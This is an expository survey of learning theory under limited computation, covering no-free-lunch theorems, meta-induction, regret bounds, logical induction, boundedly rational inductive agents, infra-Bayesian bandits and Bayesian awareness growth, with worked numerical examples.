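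A weaker result holds without the average. For any fixed method of turning data into predictions, there is a situation where it does badly and some other method does well. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version, if the learner sees fewer than half of the possible cases, there is a world in which some rule is perfect, yet the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of choosing a rule that is wrong at least an eighth of the time. Putnam's argument that every computable prior leaves something out has the same form.

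So a learner has to bring some assumption to the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that agnostic learners make this assumption explicit, because they take a list of rules as input along with the data. Choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes makes sense for any list that is short enough for the sample size, while choosing the rule with the most mistakes doesn't. This justifies the method of choosing but not the list. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise argues that the justification is always relative to a list, and that no list is justified absolutely.

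### Schurz's answer to Hume

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume asked what justifies *induction*, or reasoning from past cases to future ones. Its past success can't justify it, because relying on past success is itself induction. In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach proposed showing only that induction succeeds if any method does, rather than proving that it works. His version of induction estimated an event's long-run frequency from how often it had happened so far, and he argued that if there is no stable long-run frequency, no method could succeed.

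Reichenbach was wrong to think that a sequence is predictable only if its frequencies settle. In a sequence with one 0, then two 1s, then four 0s, then eight 1s, and so on, the share of 1s keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, but anyone who spots the pattern can predict every digit.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz applies induction to methods instead of events, and calls this *meta-induction*. His argument starts with a theorem that a learner who weights methods by their past success does nearly as well as the best of them on any sequence of events. The theorem doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past. He then points out that science has so far predicted better than rivals such as horoscopes, so a learner who weights methods this way gives science the most weight now.

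Sterkenburg thinks the argument justifies a lot, but less than it seems to. It justifies following science only for now, since the weights would shift if horoscopes started to do better. Science also has to be far ahead of its rivals. If it has ten times the weight of each of 100 rivals, it has only 10/110 of the total, or about 9%, and the rivals together could outweigh it.

Wolpert (2021) objects in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* that his theorems apply to Schurz's learner too. Averaged over all sequences, it is wrong half the time, as is every other method. Regret bounds compare methods with each other, but standard Bayesian decision theory ranks methods by expected loss and gives no reason to care about such comparisons. Wolpert also denies relying on a uniform prior. If one method beats another under some priors, it loses under others, and the two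 tie when averaged over all priors.

Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that averaging over priors reintroduces the uniform prior at a higher level. In the oatmeal example, someone who averages evenly over every way of dividing probability among the four possibilities gives each one a probability of a quarter. Schurz seems right, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald make much the same objection.

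Wolpert's stronger example is that, under some priors, choosing the method that did worst in testing beats random guessing, while cross-validation does worse than guessing. Cross-validation can therefore fail when another method succeeds. Schurz answers that the guarantee covers only methods whose predictions the learner can see. If the method of choosing the worst performer is among them and keeps predicting best, the learner will come to follow it. With this restriction, the theorem still holds, but the choice of which methods to include matters even more.

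The two sets of theorems are compatible. Suppose 100 experts guess at random about 10,000 fair coin tosses. Each expert will make 5,000 mistakes on average, and the learner's expected loss is also 5,000, as Wolpert's result requires. But the luckiest expert will typically make about 125 fewer mistakes, so the learner's regret is about 125, which is within the limit of 152. Low regret is of little use here because there is nothing to learn. If one expert were nearly always right, the same limit would ensure that the learner did almost as well as that expert, without having to know which situation it was in.

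Someone with a prior they trust should probably side with Wolpert and minimise expected loss, though someone without one can still have low regret. Schurz's argument gives reason to expect that following the weights won't turn out much worse than following the best rival, but no reason to believe that science *will* keep succeeding. Wolpert also doubts that the argument describes what scientists do, since they compare a handful of theories and don't reweight them after every observation.

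### Longer lists

If all 100 experts are wrong at least 45% of the time, a learner with low regret will be wrong about as often. The obvious remedy is a longer list of experts, which requires relatively little extra data. Going from 100 experts to 10,000 raises the limit on regret over 10,000 rounds from 152 to 215.

A longer list can even help when the environment changes. Suppose one expert is perfect for the first 5,000 of 10,000 rounds and always wrong afterwards, while another is the reverse. Each makes 5,000 mistakes, so a learner could be wrong half the time and have no regret. The learner could add every plan of the form "follow this expert, then switch to that one after round *t*". With 100 experts, this adds about 99 million plans, but the limit on regret is still only about 303.

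The fan could also put all 3.7 billion ways of ordering and directing ten cues on the list, with a limit of about 332. The fan would then not need to find a good order in advance. But running the algorithm as written would require updating 3.7 billion weights after every match, so the fan would still face the kind of heavy computation that complexity theorists worried about in the search for a good order.

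Sometimes there are shortcuts, but they often depend on realizability. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that many natural problems are easy to learn if some rule on the list is perfect and intractable if none is. One well-known case can be pictured as a lamp with 60 switches that lights up when an odd number of certain switches are on. The learner wants to find out which switches matter. If the data are perfect, each observation is an equation, and the learner can solve these simultaneous equations in a few hundred thousand steps.

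If the lamp is faulty and no set of switches fits every observation, one wrong equation spoils the ones combined with it, and finding the set that fits the most observations is NP-hard. More data wouldn't help. Although there are 2<sup>60</sup> possible sets, by the agnostic formula 37,510 observations are enough to get within 5% of the best one, with 99% confidence. But there is no known fast way to find such a set from those observations.

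Valiant's original definition required the learner to be fast as well as accurate. Much of the later theory, including most of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's results on sample sizes, treats speed as a separate question. But a bounded reasoner can't separate speed from accuracy, because a guarantee about a rule is useless if the reasoner can't find the rule in time.

### When actions affect what the learner sees

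A fan learns from every match how each expert did, including the experts the fan ignored. But when people have to choose an action, they often don't learn how the alternatives would have turned out. For example, a shop owner who charges $2 doesn't find out how many customers would have paid $5.

If each expert recommends a different action, the learner gets information about only one of them per round. Kosoy and Pathak point out that regret then grows with the square root of the number of options, rather than the square root of that number's logarithm. With a million experts and 10,000 rounds, the fan's regret is at most about 263. For someone who sees only the results of their own actions, the bound is √(10,000 × 1,000,000), or 100,000, leaving out constant factors. That is ten times the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing.

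Regret also becomes a worse standard when the environment reacts. Suppose a rival shop responds to the owner's low price by cutting its own. Regret compares what the owner earned with what a $5 price would have earned against the prices the rival actually charged. But the rival might have kept its price high if the owner had, and regret doesn't account for this. An owner with no regret may therefore still have started a price war that cost both shops money.

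Long series of actions are harder still to learn. An example is a lock that opens only after 30 correct choices between left and right and gives no sign of progress. Each attempt tests only one of over a billion possible sequences, so the learner should expect to need hundreds of millions of attempts. For a list of a billion rules about papayas, about 21,000 papayas would be enough, because every papaya tests every rule.

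Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, studies how general this problem is. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and an agnostic learner tries to do nearly as well as the best policy on a list, without assuming that the list contains an ideal one. Li describes the theory for cases like the papayas as more or less complete. For learners that act, the number of attempts depends heavily on how they are allowed to explore, for example on whether they can return to an earlier situation and try something else. Li also proves that in some environments any such learner needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Methods that estimate the value of each situation can avoid this exponential growth in environments of the same kind, but they normally need stronger assumptions about those values.

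An agent that acts over long periods may therefore be unable to get a guarantee that assumes nothing about its environment. Kosoy and Pathak look for a compromise in which the list contains a true hypothesis, but each hypothesis describes only part of the environment.

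## Agents that learn from partial hypotheses

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the reasoner might observe. A partial hypothesis covers much less, such as one pattern among mathematical statements, the reward from a certain way of choosing, or a few features of the environment. Theorists have built a formal theory of learning on each of these kinds of hypothesis, and in all three the reasoner never has a complete model of its world.

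### Beliefs as market prices

Savage's bet on a remote digit of π is a problem for Bayesians because the laws of probability don't allow doubt about mathematics. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, since a true mathematical statement follows from anything. A coherent reasoner can't give a statement a lower probability than something that implies it, so it must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces coherence with a weaker requirement that a computer can meet.

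Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every statement in a formal language. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70%. A slower process, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds to a list of proved statements. Traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader is any program that can compute its trades for day *n* in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

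Let *T<sub>i</sub>* be a trader's trades on day *i*, and let *W* be any way of calling statements true or false that fits what the search has proved by day *n*. The trader *exploits* the reasoner if the possible values of its holdings,

$$W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big),$$

have no upper limit over time but never fall below some fixed loss. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits it.

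The requirement has so many consequences because each trader needs to know very little. If a statement costs 45 cents and its negation costs 35 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of receiving $1, without knowing what the statement is about. Another trader could buy a statement whenever its price falls below 40 cents and sell when it rises above 60. If the price kept moving between those levels, this trader's profits would have no limit, so the price of every statement must eventually settle.

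A program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and take longer and longer to run on larger inputs. A trader can buy "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" whenever it costs less than 95 cents, wait for the run to finish, collect $1 and repeat. To avoid exploitation, the reasoner must come to price these statements near $1 long before anyone could check them by running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

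When a logical inductor can find no pattern, it relies on frequencies. If no fast method can predict the remote digits of π, it learns to give about 10% to the claim that such a digit is a 7. It also never becomes certain about statements that the axioms can neither prove nor refute, because their prices settle strictly between $0 and $1. If such a price sank toward zero, a trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a share once the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another once it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than its dollar, but it would keep gaining shares that might be worth $1 each, since no proof ever rules the statement out.

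### Calibration and its exceptions

Logical inductors are calibrated in the long run, under some conditions. Suppose a program can quickly list a sequence of statements that proofs will eventually settle, and a logical inductor gives infinitely many of them probabilities near 80%. If the share of those that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove the stronger result that, for such sequences, no fast method of selecting statements, even one that uses the inductor's probabilities, can find a group whose probabilities stay too high or too low on average.

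The qualification matters when statements come in clusters. For example, statements might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the statements in a block are true if a remote digit of π chosen for that block is even, and false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should give every statement a probability of 50%. But each block is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones together, so when a block ends, at least 90% of the statements so far have the same truth value as that block. The reasoner's estimates therefore look badly calibrated almost all the time, though nobody with the same computing power could have done better. This can't happen if the reasoner learns how each chosen case turned out before it has to assign a probability to the next one, and its average error then shrinks to zero.

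### What logical induction costs

Garrabrant's team also gave a program that meets the requirement. On day *n* it takes the first *n* entries on a list of all possible traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into a single trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true.

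Such prices exist only because traders must respond smoothly, changing their orders a little when prices change a little. Without that rule, a trader could buy the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, and every price would be wrong. With the rule, a logical inductor can hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, which is useful for a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about.

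The program is far too slow to use. Its inventors call its running time "abysmal" and don't give an exact figure, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and prices. The program also doesn't prioritize useful questions, and a user can't make it work on a particular conjecture first.

The deeper problem is that nobody can say when the beliefs will become good, even with a faster computer. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any level of confidence, a deadline after which the statement's price would stay above that level if the statement were provable. Anyone could then test whether a statement was provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a price at or below one of the levels after that level's deadline. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement never settles at $1. But no program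 can decide provability in general, so none can calculate the deadlines.

The requirement also allows bad prices on any finite number of days. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the reasoner would still be a logical inductor. The requirement therefore guarantees nothing about what the reasoner believes on a given day.

Mercier and colleagues had dismissed priors that a computer can calculate only in the limit, and their objection also applies to these prices. The prices are fully consistent with logic only in the limit, and only the limiting prices predict sequences of observations at least as well as Solomonoff's method, up to a constant factor. Putnam's argument still holds against the prices that a computer actually produces.

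*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve properties that philosophers and logicians have wanted in a reasoner unsure of mathematics. The researchers designed logical inductors to have only two of these, being computable and being hard to exploit, and the other ten followed. This is good evidence that the definition of a logical inductor captures something about reasoning well with too little computing power, though it doesn't help anyone reason well by a deadline.

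### Testing hypotheses that promise more

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't choose actions. An agent could pick whichever action looks best according to the inductor's prices, but nothing corrects a false belief about an action the agent never takes. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) presents a theory that relies only on the rewards the agent actually receives.

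In each round *t*, the agent chooses one option from a finite set and states an estimate *e<sub>t</sub>* of the reward it will earn. It then receives a reward *r<sub>t</sub>* between 0 and 1. A hypothesis also names an option and a number in each round. Oesterheld and colleagues call the option its recommendation and the number its promise, *h<sub>t</sub>*. A hypothesis need not describe the environment. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* for a list of hypotheses if it meets two conditions.

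**No overestimation.** On average in the long run, its estimates are no higher than its rewards:

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

**Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have grounds for turning it down. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some set of rounds *M*, and the hypothesis's record,

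$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t),$$

has to fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent turns it down.

Each condition is weak on its own, because an agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, and could avoid turning down any hypothesis by always estimating 1. An agent that meets both conditions must earn what any trustworthy hypothesis offers.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how this works with another bet on π. In round *t* the agent chooses between a bet that pays the 2<sup>*t*</sup>-th binary digit of π, either 0 or 1, and a sure payoff *x<sub>t</sub>* that changes from round to round.

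1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payoff and promises exactly *x<sub>t</sub>*. It keeps its promise every time, so its record stays at zero and never falls. The agent can therefore turn it down only finitely often, and its estimate must eventually be at least *x<sub>t</sub>* in every round.
2. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the rounds it picks for testing will pay 0.5 on average, and the record will rise by about 0.01 per test. So the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same goes for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, which pushes the estimate up to 0.5 in the limit.
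3. The agent's estimate is now at least the larger of *x<sub>t</sub>* and 0.5. Since it may not overestimate, it must earn that much on average.
4. The only way to earn that much is to take the digit when *x<sub>t</sub>* is below 0.5 and the sure payoff when it is above 0.5, except in a vanishing share of rounds.

For example, if the sure payoff alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, an agent that always takes it averages 0.45, and one that always takes the digit averages 0.5. The agent in the theorem averages 0.55. A hypothesis that predicts 0.9 from the digit doesn't mislead this agent for long, because the hypothesis's record drops by about 0.4 per test.

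Oesterheld and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that an agent with this much computing power can't predict the digits. If a fast method of predicting them existed and was on the list, the agent would learn to use it and earn more.

The coverage condition also deals with the shop owner who charges $2, earns $80 a day and never finds out that $5 would bring in $150. Suppose the owner's list includes a hypothesis that recommends $5 and promises $140. Because that is more than the owner earns, the owner has to keep testing the hypothesis or start believing it. Each test brings in $10 more than promised, so the owner can't keep rejecting it. The owner's sales model may be as wrong as before, but the owner no longer relies on it to choose which prices to try.

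### When low regret is the wrong goal

Regret is a poor guide when the environment predicts the agent, as it was for the shop owner whose low price started a price war. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent chooses between two options. The safe option gives a reward of 0.5 for certain. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this very problem, and 0 otherwise, so an agent that takes it always gets nothing. A perfect Bayesian that chooses without randomising runs into a contradiction. If it knows that it will take the safe option, the other one is worth 1 and looks better, but if it knows that it will take the other one, that option is worth 0 and the safe one looks better.

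Their agent learns to take the 0.5, because a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises 0.5 is always right. Yet by the usual measure this agent's regret is 0.5 in every round, since the other option "would have" paid 1. An agent that doesn't randomise gets the lowest regret by taking each option half the time. Its regret is then 0.25 per round, but it also earns only 0.25 per round, half of what it could have earned.

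Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by running an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The winner chooses the action, pays its bid and keeps the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much go broke. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance that adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so even a bankrupt one can eventually be tested again. If every hypothesis runs within some time limit per round, the agent needs only slightly more time than that limit, far less than logical induction needs.

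Even with this guarantee, an agent that meets both conditions may choose badly for any finite number of rounds. The theory also covers only the current reward, so a test today would not count as a worse choice for ruining every option the agent would have tomorrow. The theory therefore suits repeated bets much better than irreversible decisions.

### Agents that must model one another

Other agents are the hardest part of most environments to model, because they may be modelling the agent in return. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other uses some strategy from a list. Alice wants a strategy that does well against everything on the list, but as Kosoy and Pathak explain, that strategy may not be on the list. If it isn't and Alice uses it, Bob's assumption about her is false. If Bob reasons the same way, her assumption about him is false too. The *grain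 of truth problem* is to find a natural and general list that includes the strategies that do well against everything on it. Researchers have made some progress using reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the oracle, but the problem remains open.

Oesterheld and colleagues run into the same obstacle. Apart from trivial cases, an agent that satisfies their conditions for every hypothesis computable within a given time limit can't run within that limit. So two such agents can't be on each other's lists of hypotheses. The conditions don't require this, though, and still make sense when the agents interact.

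When two such agents play each other repeatedly, many outcomes are possible. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. Each agent will average at least 0.2 in the long run, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. For almost any pattern of play in which both average more than 0.2, there are agents of this kind that settle close to it. Both might always cooperate, or one might defect in half the rounds while the other always cooperates, for averages of 0.8 and 0.3. Oesterheld and colleagues present the possibility of cooperation as an advantage, but neither player can use the theory to predict which of these outcomes will occur.

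Agents that can read each other's programs can cooperate by proving things about each other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If the axioms prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then they also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it is provable, both programs will find a proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The axioms prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem they also prove that both FairBots cooperate.

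Neither program contains a full model of the other or has to run it. But FairBot needs access to its opponent's code, and a real version has to limit the length of the proofs it searches. How high that limit must be for two copies to cooperate is an open question. Levine suggests using logical induction when an agent hasn't yet found a proof, since it would give the agent a degree of confidence that the other will cooperate.

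### Hypotheses that leave things open

Vanessa Kosoy and her collaborators have worked since 2020 on a theory called infra-Bayesianism, which deals more directly with environments too complex to model. Each hypothesis specifies some features of the environment without assigning probabilities to the rest. The theory represents a hypothesis as a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions, and the agent judges an action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set.

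Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. A player names red or black, and wins $1 if the ball drawn is that colour or yellow. The player should name black under the worst-case rule, because black wins on 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mixture, while red wins on only 30 if none of the balls are yellow.

Suppose the player can wait until someone draws the ball and announces that it isn't yellow. If the player applies Bayes' rule to each distribution and compares the worst cases again, the answer changes, because there may be no black balls, while red has at least a one in three chance. The player therefore abandons the original plan after hearing news they had already allowed for when making it.

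Infra-Bayesians avoid this by tracking what the player would have won if things had gone differently. An urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, which would have won the dollar anyway. When the player includes that value, every mixture again gives black a total of two in three, and the player sticks to the plan. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements this updating rule in a working program.

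### The robust-bandit game

Kosoy and Pathak study learning with such hypotheses as a game against an adversary. "Bandit" is the usual name for problems of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, after the slot machine, and the options are called arms. The learner knows the arms, the possible outcomes, the reward for each combination and the list of hypotheses. At the start, the adversary secretly picks a hypothesis *h\** from the list as the true one. Then, in each of *T* rounds:

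1. The learner picks an arm *x*.
2. The adversary picks any distribution *P* in the credal set *h\**(*x*).
3. Chance draws an outcome *y* from *P*, the learner sees it, and the learner receives the reward *r*(*x*, *y*).

The standard of comparison is the best amount that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee in each round. Let *v*(*x*) be the lowest expected reward that arm *x* can bring under any distribution the adversary may pick for it. The standard is then

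$$V^* = \max_x \; v(x),$$

and the learner's regret is *T* times *V\** minus its expected total reward. This is an easier standard than the best arm in hindsight. If the adversary is kinder than it has to be, regret can be negative.

For example, a café owner decides each day how much to spend on advertising, up to $50. The owner makes $2 on each cup of tea and $1 on each cup of coffee. Each of the owner's hypotheses specifies that spending *x* dollars leads to average sales of 100 + *kx* cups, for some number *k*, but leaves the split between tea and coffee open. In the worst case everyone drinks coffee, and the owner makes an average of 100 + *kx* − *x* dollars. If *k* is 2, the owner can guarantee an average of $150 a day by spending all $50, whereas spending nothing gives the best guarantee if *k* is 0.5. The owner therefore has to learn about *k* but never has to predict the split, which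 might depend on the weather, fashion or a rival who is watching.

Kosoy and Pathak prove their main result for problems like this one, where rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. They require the arms and the outcomes to fill a ball in some number of dimensions, along with a technical condition on how the equations cut through it. Their learner runs in polynomial time, and its regret is of order √*T*, up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, √*T* is 1,000, or 0.1% of the rounds. The regret bound also depends on the number of dimensions and other features of the problem, but no learner can improve on the √*T* growth rate.

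The learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. It starts with a narrow guess about which average outcomes the adversary can produce, so it tends to overrate the arms. It picks an arm that looks best in the worst case and keeps playing it while the average outcome stays close to the guess, earning about what it expected. When the average strays too far, the learner widens the guess and chooses again. This happens only about log *T* times, and the learner loses about √*T* in reward each time. It may never learn everything about the true hypothesis, because it learns nothing about outcomes the adversary could produce but doesn't, though those outcomes don't reduce its reward.

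Any of three small changes makes the problem NP-hard: letting the outcomes fill a simplex (the shape formed by all the ways of dividing a whole into shares), letting the arms fill a general solid with flat faces, or making the equations slightly more complicated. In all these cases, even a learner that knew the true hypothesis could not always find the best arm quickly. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm from the true hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard. Leaving most of the environment out of a hypothesis therefore saves computation only when what remains has a convenient shape. Typical cases may still be easier.

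### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues tested their program in May 2026 on problems small enough to check by hand. In one of them, each of two arms gives a reward of 1 or 0. The first gives 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change in any way from round to round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4.

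Compared with always pulling the better arm, the infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3 per round, which happens when the first arm's probability is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4. An agent that always pulls the first arm can lose 0.5. But Aryal's team compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and they acknowledge that a Bayesian with an even spread over the allowed range would pull the second arm too. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps pulling the second arm however often the first does better. Its losses against the better arm can therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though it has no regret by Kosoy and Pathak's standard.

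A second test used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about making a choice that someone has already predicted. The first box always holds $1. The second holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. If the predictor's accuracy is α, taking only the second box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking only the second is better when α is above 0.55. The agent correctly switched at that point. However, it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the test checked its calculations rather than its ability to learn.

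Learning mattered more in the "trap bandit". One arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also sometimes carries a 1,000-point penalty. The reported losses are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of this penalty on each pull. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent left that probability unspecified and prepared for the worst case. Some of the Bayesian agents were "greedy" and always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. Others used Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts as if it were true.

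| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Thompson Bayesian | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson Bayesian | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
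| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson Bayesian | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesians who were badly wrong about the risk, and exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian who was right about it. But it did worse than the greedy Bayesian when most worlds were safe. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 points, so the agent's median regret of 39.6 means that it pulled that arm in 99 out of 100 rounds. The greedy Bayesian lost almost nothing in a typical run. Even if it had lost the full 960 points in every risky world, its average regret would have risen by only 9.6 points.

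The payoffs explain the pattern. The better-looking arm earns 0.4 more per pull than the other arm in a safe world and 9.6 less in a risky one. For someone who knows which arm is which, pulling it once is worth the risk only if the chance of a risky world is below 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids that arm whatever the chance is. This is sensible for someone who has no idea whether the chance is 1% or 99%, but it wastes reward when there is good evidence that the chance is low.

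### What a partial hypothesis still has to get right

Kosoy and Pathak's bound holds for any number of rounds, unlike the long-run guarantees for logical inductors and for Oesterheld's agents, but it assumes that one hypothesis on the list is true. This is a weaker form of realizability, because a hypothesis that specifies less is easier to satisfy. The café owner's assumption remains true however customers' taste for tea changes. It becomes false if a new office block next door doubles the number of customers, and the bound is then no longer guaranteed.

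The owner could protect against this by adding vaguer hypotheses. A hypothesis that allows every possible outcome can't be false, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward, so any agent would have low regret against it. In the experiment with two changing arms, the guarantee of 0.4 came entirely from the assumption that the second arm's probability never fell below 0.4. If it could fall to 0.1, the agent could count on only 0.3, from the first arm, and if both could fall to zero, it could count on no reward. Someone has to decide how much to assume, since stronger assumptions let the agent count on more reward but are more likely to be false.

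The learner must also have a complete list of possible outcomes before the game begins. A credal set can leave the probability of rain at a picnic entirely open, but only if rain is on the list. If nobody thought of a bicycle race closing the road, no distribution in any of the sets includes it, so the host's plan for the worst case does not cover it.

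## The sceptical case from possibilities nobody has thought of

A picnic host who thinks a road race has a one in 1,000 chance of happening can learn from evidence. Suppose on the drive to the park they see barriers and flags, which are 1,000 times as likely on a race day as on any other. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a race rises to about 50%. A host who has never thought of a race has no prior probability of one to update. Seeing the same barriers, this host will raise the probability of something they have already thought of, such as roadworks, and may become quite sure of it.

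An obvious repair is to add "something else" to the list. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis. But to apply Bayes' rule, the host needs to know how likely the barriers are if the catch-all is true, and that depends on what the something else is. Barriers are likely if it is a race and unlikely if it is a swarm of bees. Many philosophers therefore think that catch-alls are defective and that Bayesians need a new rule for new possibilities. De Canson disagrees in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, arguing that thinking of a new possibility refines the possibilities a Bayesian already has. On this view, the host would be dividing up "something else" when the race came to mind, but would still have to decide how much of its probability to give the race.

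### Keeping the old ratios

Every term in Bayes' rule refers to something the person using it has already considered. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, conclude that standard Bayesianism has no rule for what to do when the set of possibilities changes.

The set of possibilities a person has thought of can change in at least two ways. Suppose someone is wondering what film the local cinema is showing, and has thought only of thrillers and comedies, in French or German. Realising that it could be a drama is an *expansion*, because the old list of genres was incomplete. If they instead realise that the language could be easy or hard to follow, they split each old possibility in two, which is a *refinement*.

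The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for both. In ordinary Bayesian learning, possibilities only ever drop out, but Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, point out that history often goes the other way. Columbus presumably considered sinking, turning back and reaching India, but could not have considered finding a continent he had never heard of. Under their rule, the probabilities of any two of the old, mutually exclusive possibilities *A* and *B* keep the same ratio:

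$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

If the filmgoer gave thrillers 60% and comedies 40%, and now gives dramas 20%, the others should fall to 48% and 32%. Ruling out dramas later would restore the original 60% and 40% by Bayes' rule, so the proposal amounts to running Bayes' rule backwards. Karni and Vierø derive it from axioms about rational choice, one of which is that people's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which actions they are considering. But the proposal doesn't determine the 20%, which the filmgoer has to choose in some other way.

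### When the ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson give an everyday counterexample. Someone sees their partner, who had claimed to be working late, going into their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they could be planning a surprise birthday party, which had not occurred to the person. This new possibility makes an affair less likely compared with an innocent friendship, so the ratio between two old possibilities has changed, and nothing about the change seems irrational.

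A defender of the rule could split the episode into two steps, so that the ratios stay fixed when the person thinks of the party and change when the person then learns something. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a rule that combines growing awareness with ordinary conditioning, and reverse Bayesianism is the special case where the conditioning changes nothing. Steele and Stefánsson reject the split as artificial, because nothing seems to prompt the second step. The friend may know about the party, so the remark might carry some information, but the idea would have made the affair seem less likely even if the person had thought of it unprompted.

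Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives two examples that cause more trouble. In one, a guest at a flat hears singing in the shower. The guest knows of two residents, the landlord and a tenant called Bob, and gives each a 50% chance of being the singer. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant. The landlord and Bob should stay equally likely, perhaps at a third each, so the chance that the singer is a tenant rises above 50%.

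In the other example, someone is about to see a fair coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so they give heads and a lion a 50% chance each. They then realise that some coins show Stonehenge on the tails side instead. Heads and tails should still be equally likely, so the chance of a lion should fall below 50%.

The old probabilities have exactly the same structure in both examples, with the lion corresponding to Bob and tails to "a tenant". But the guest should keep the ratio between the landlord and *Bob*, while the person with the coin should keep the ratio between heads and *tails*. So no rule that uses only the old probabilities can give the right answer in both cases.

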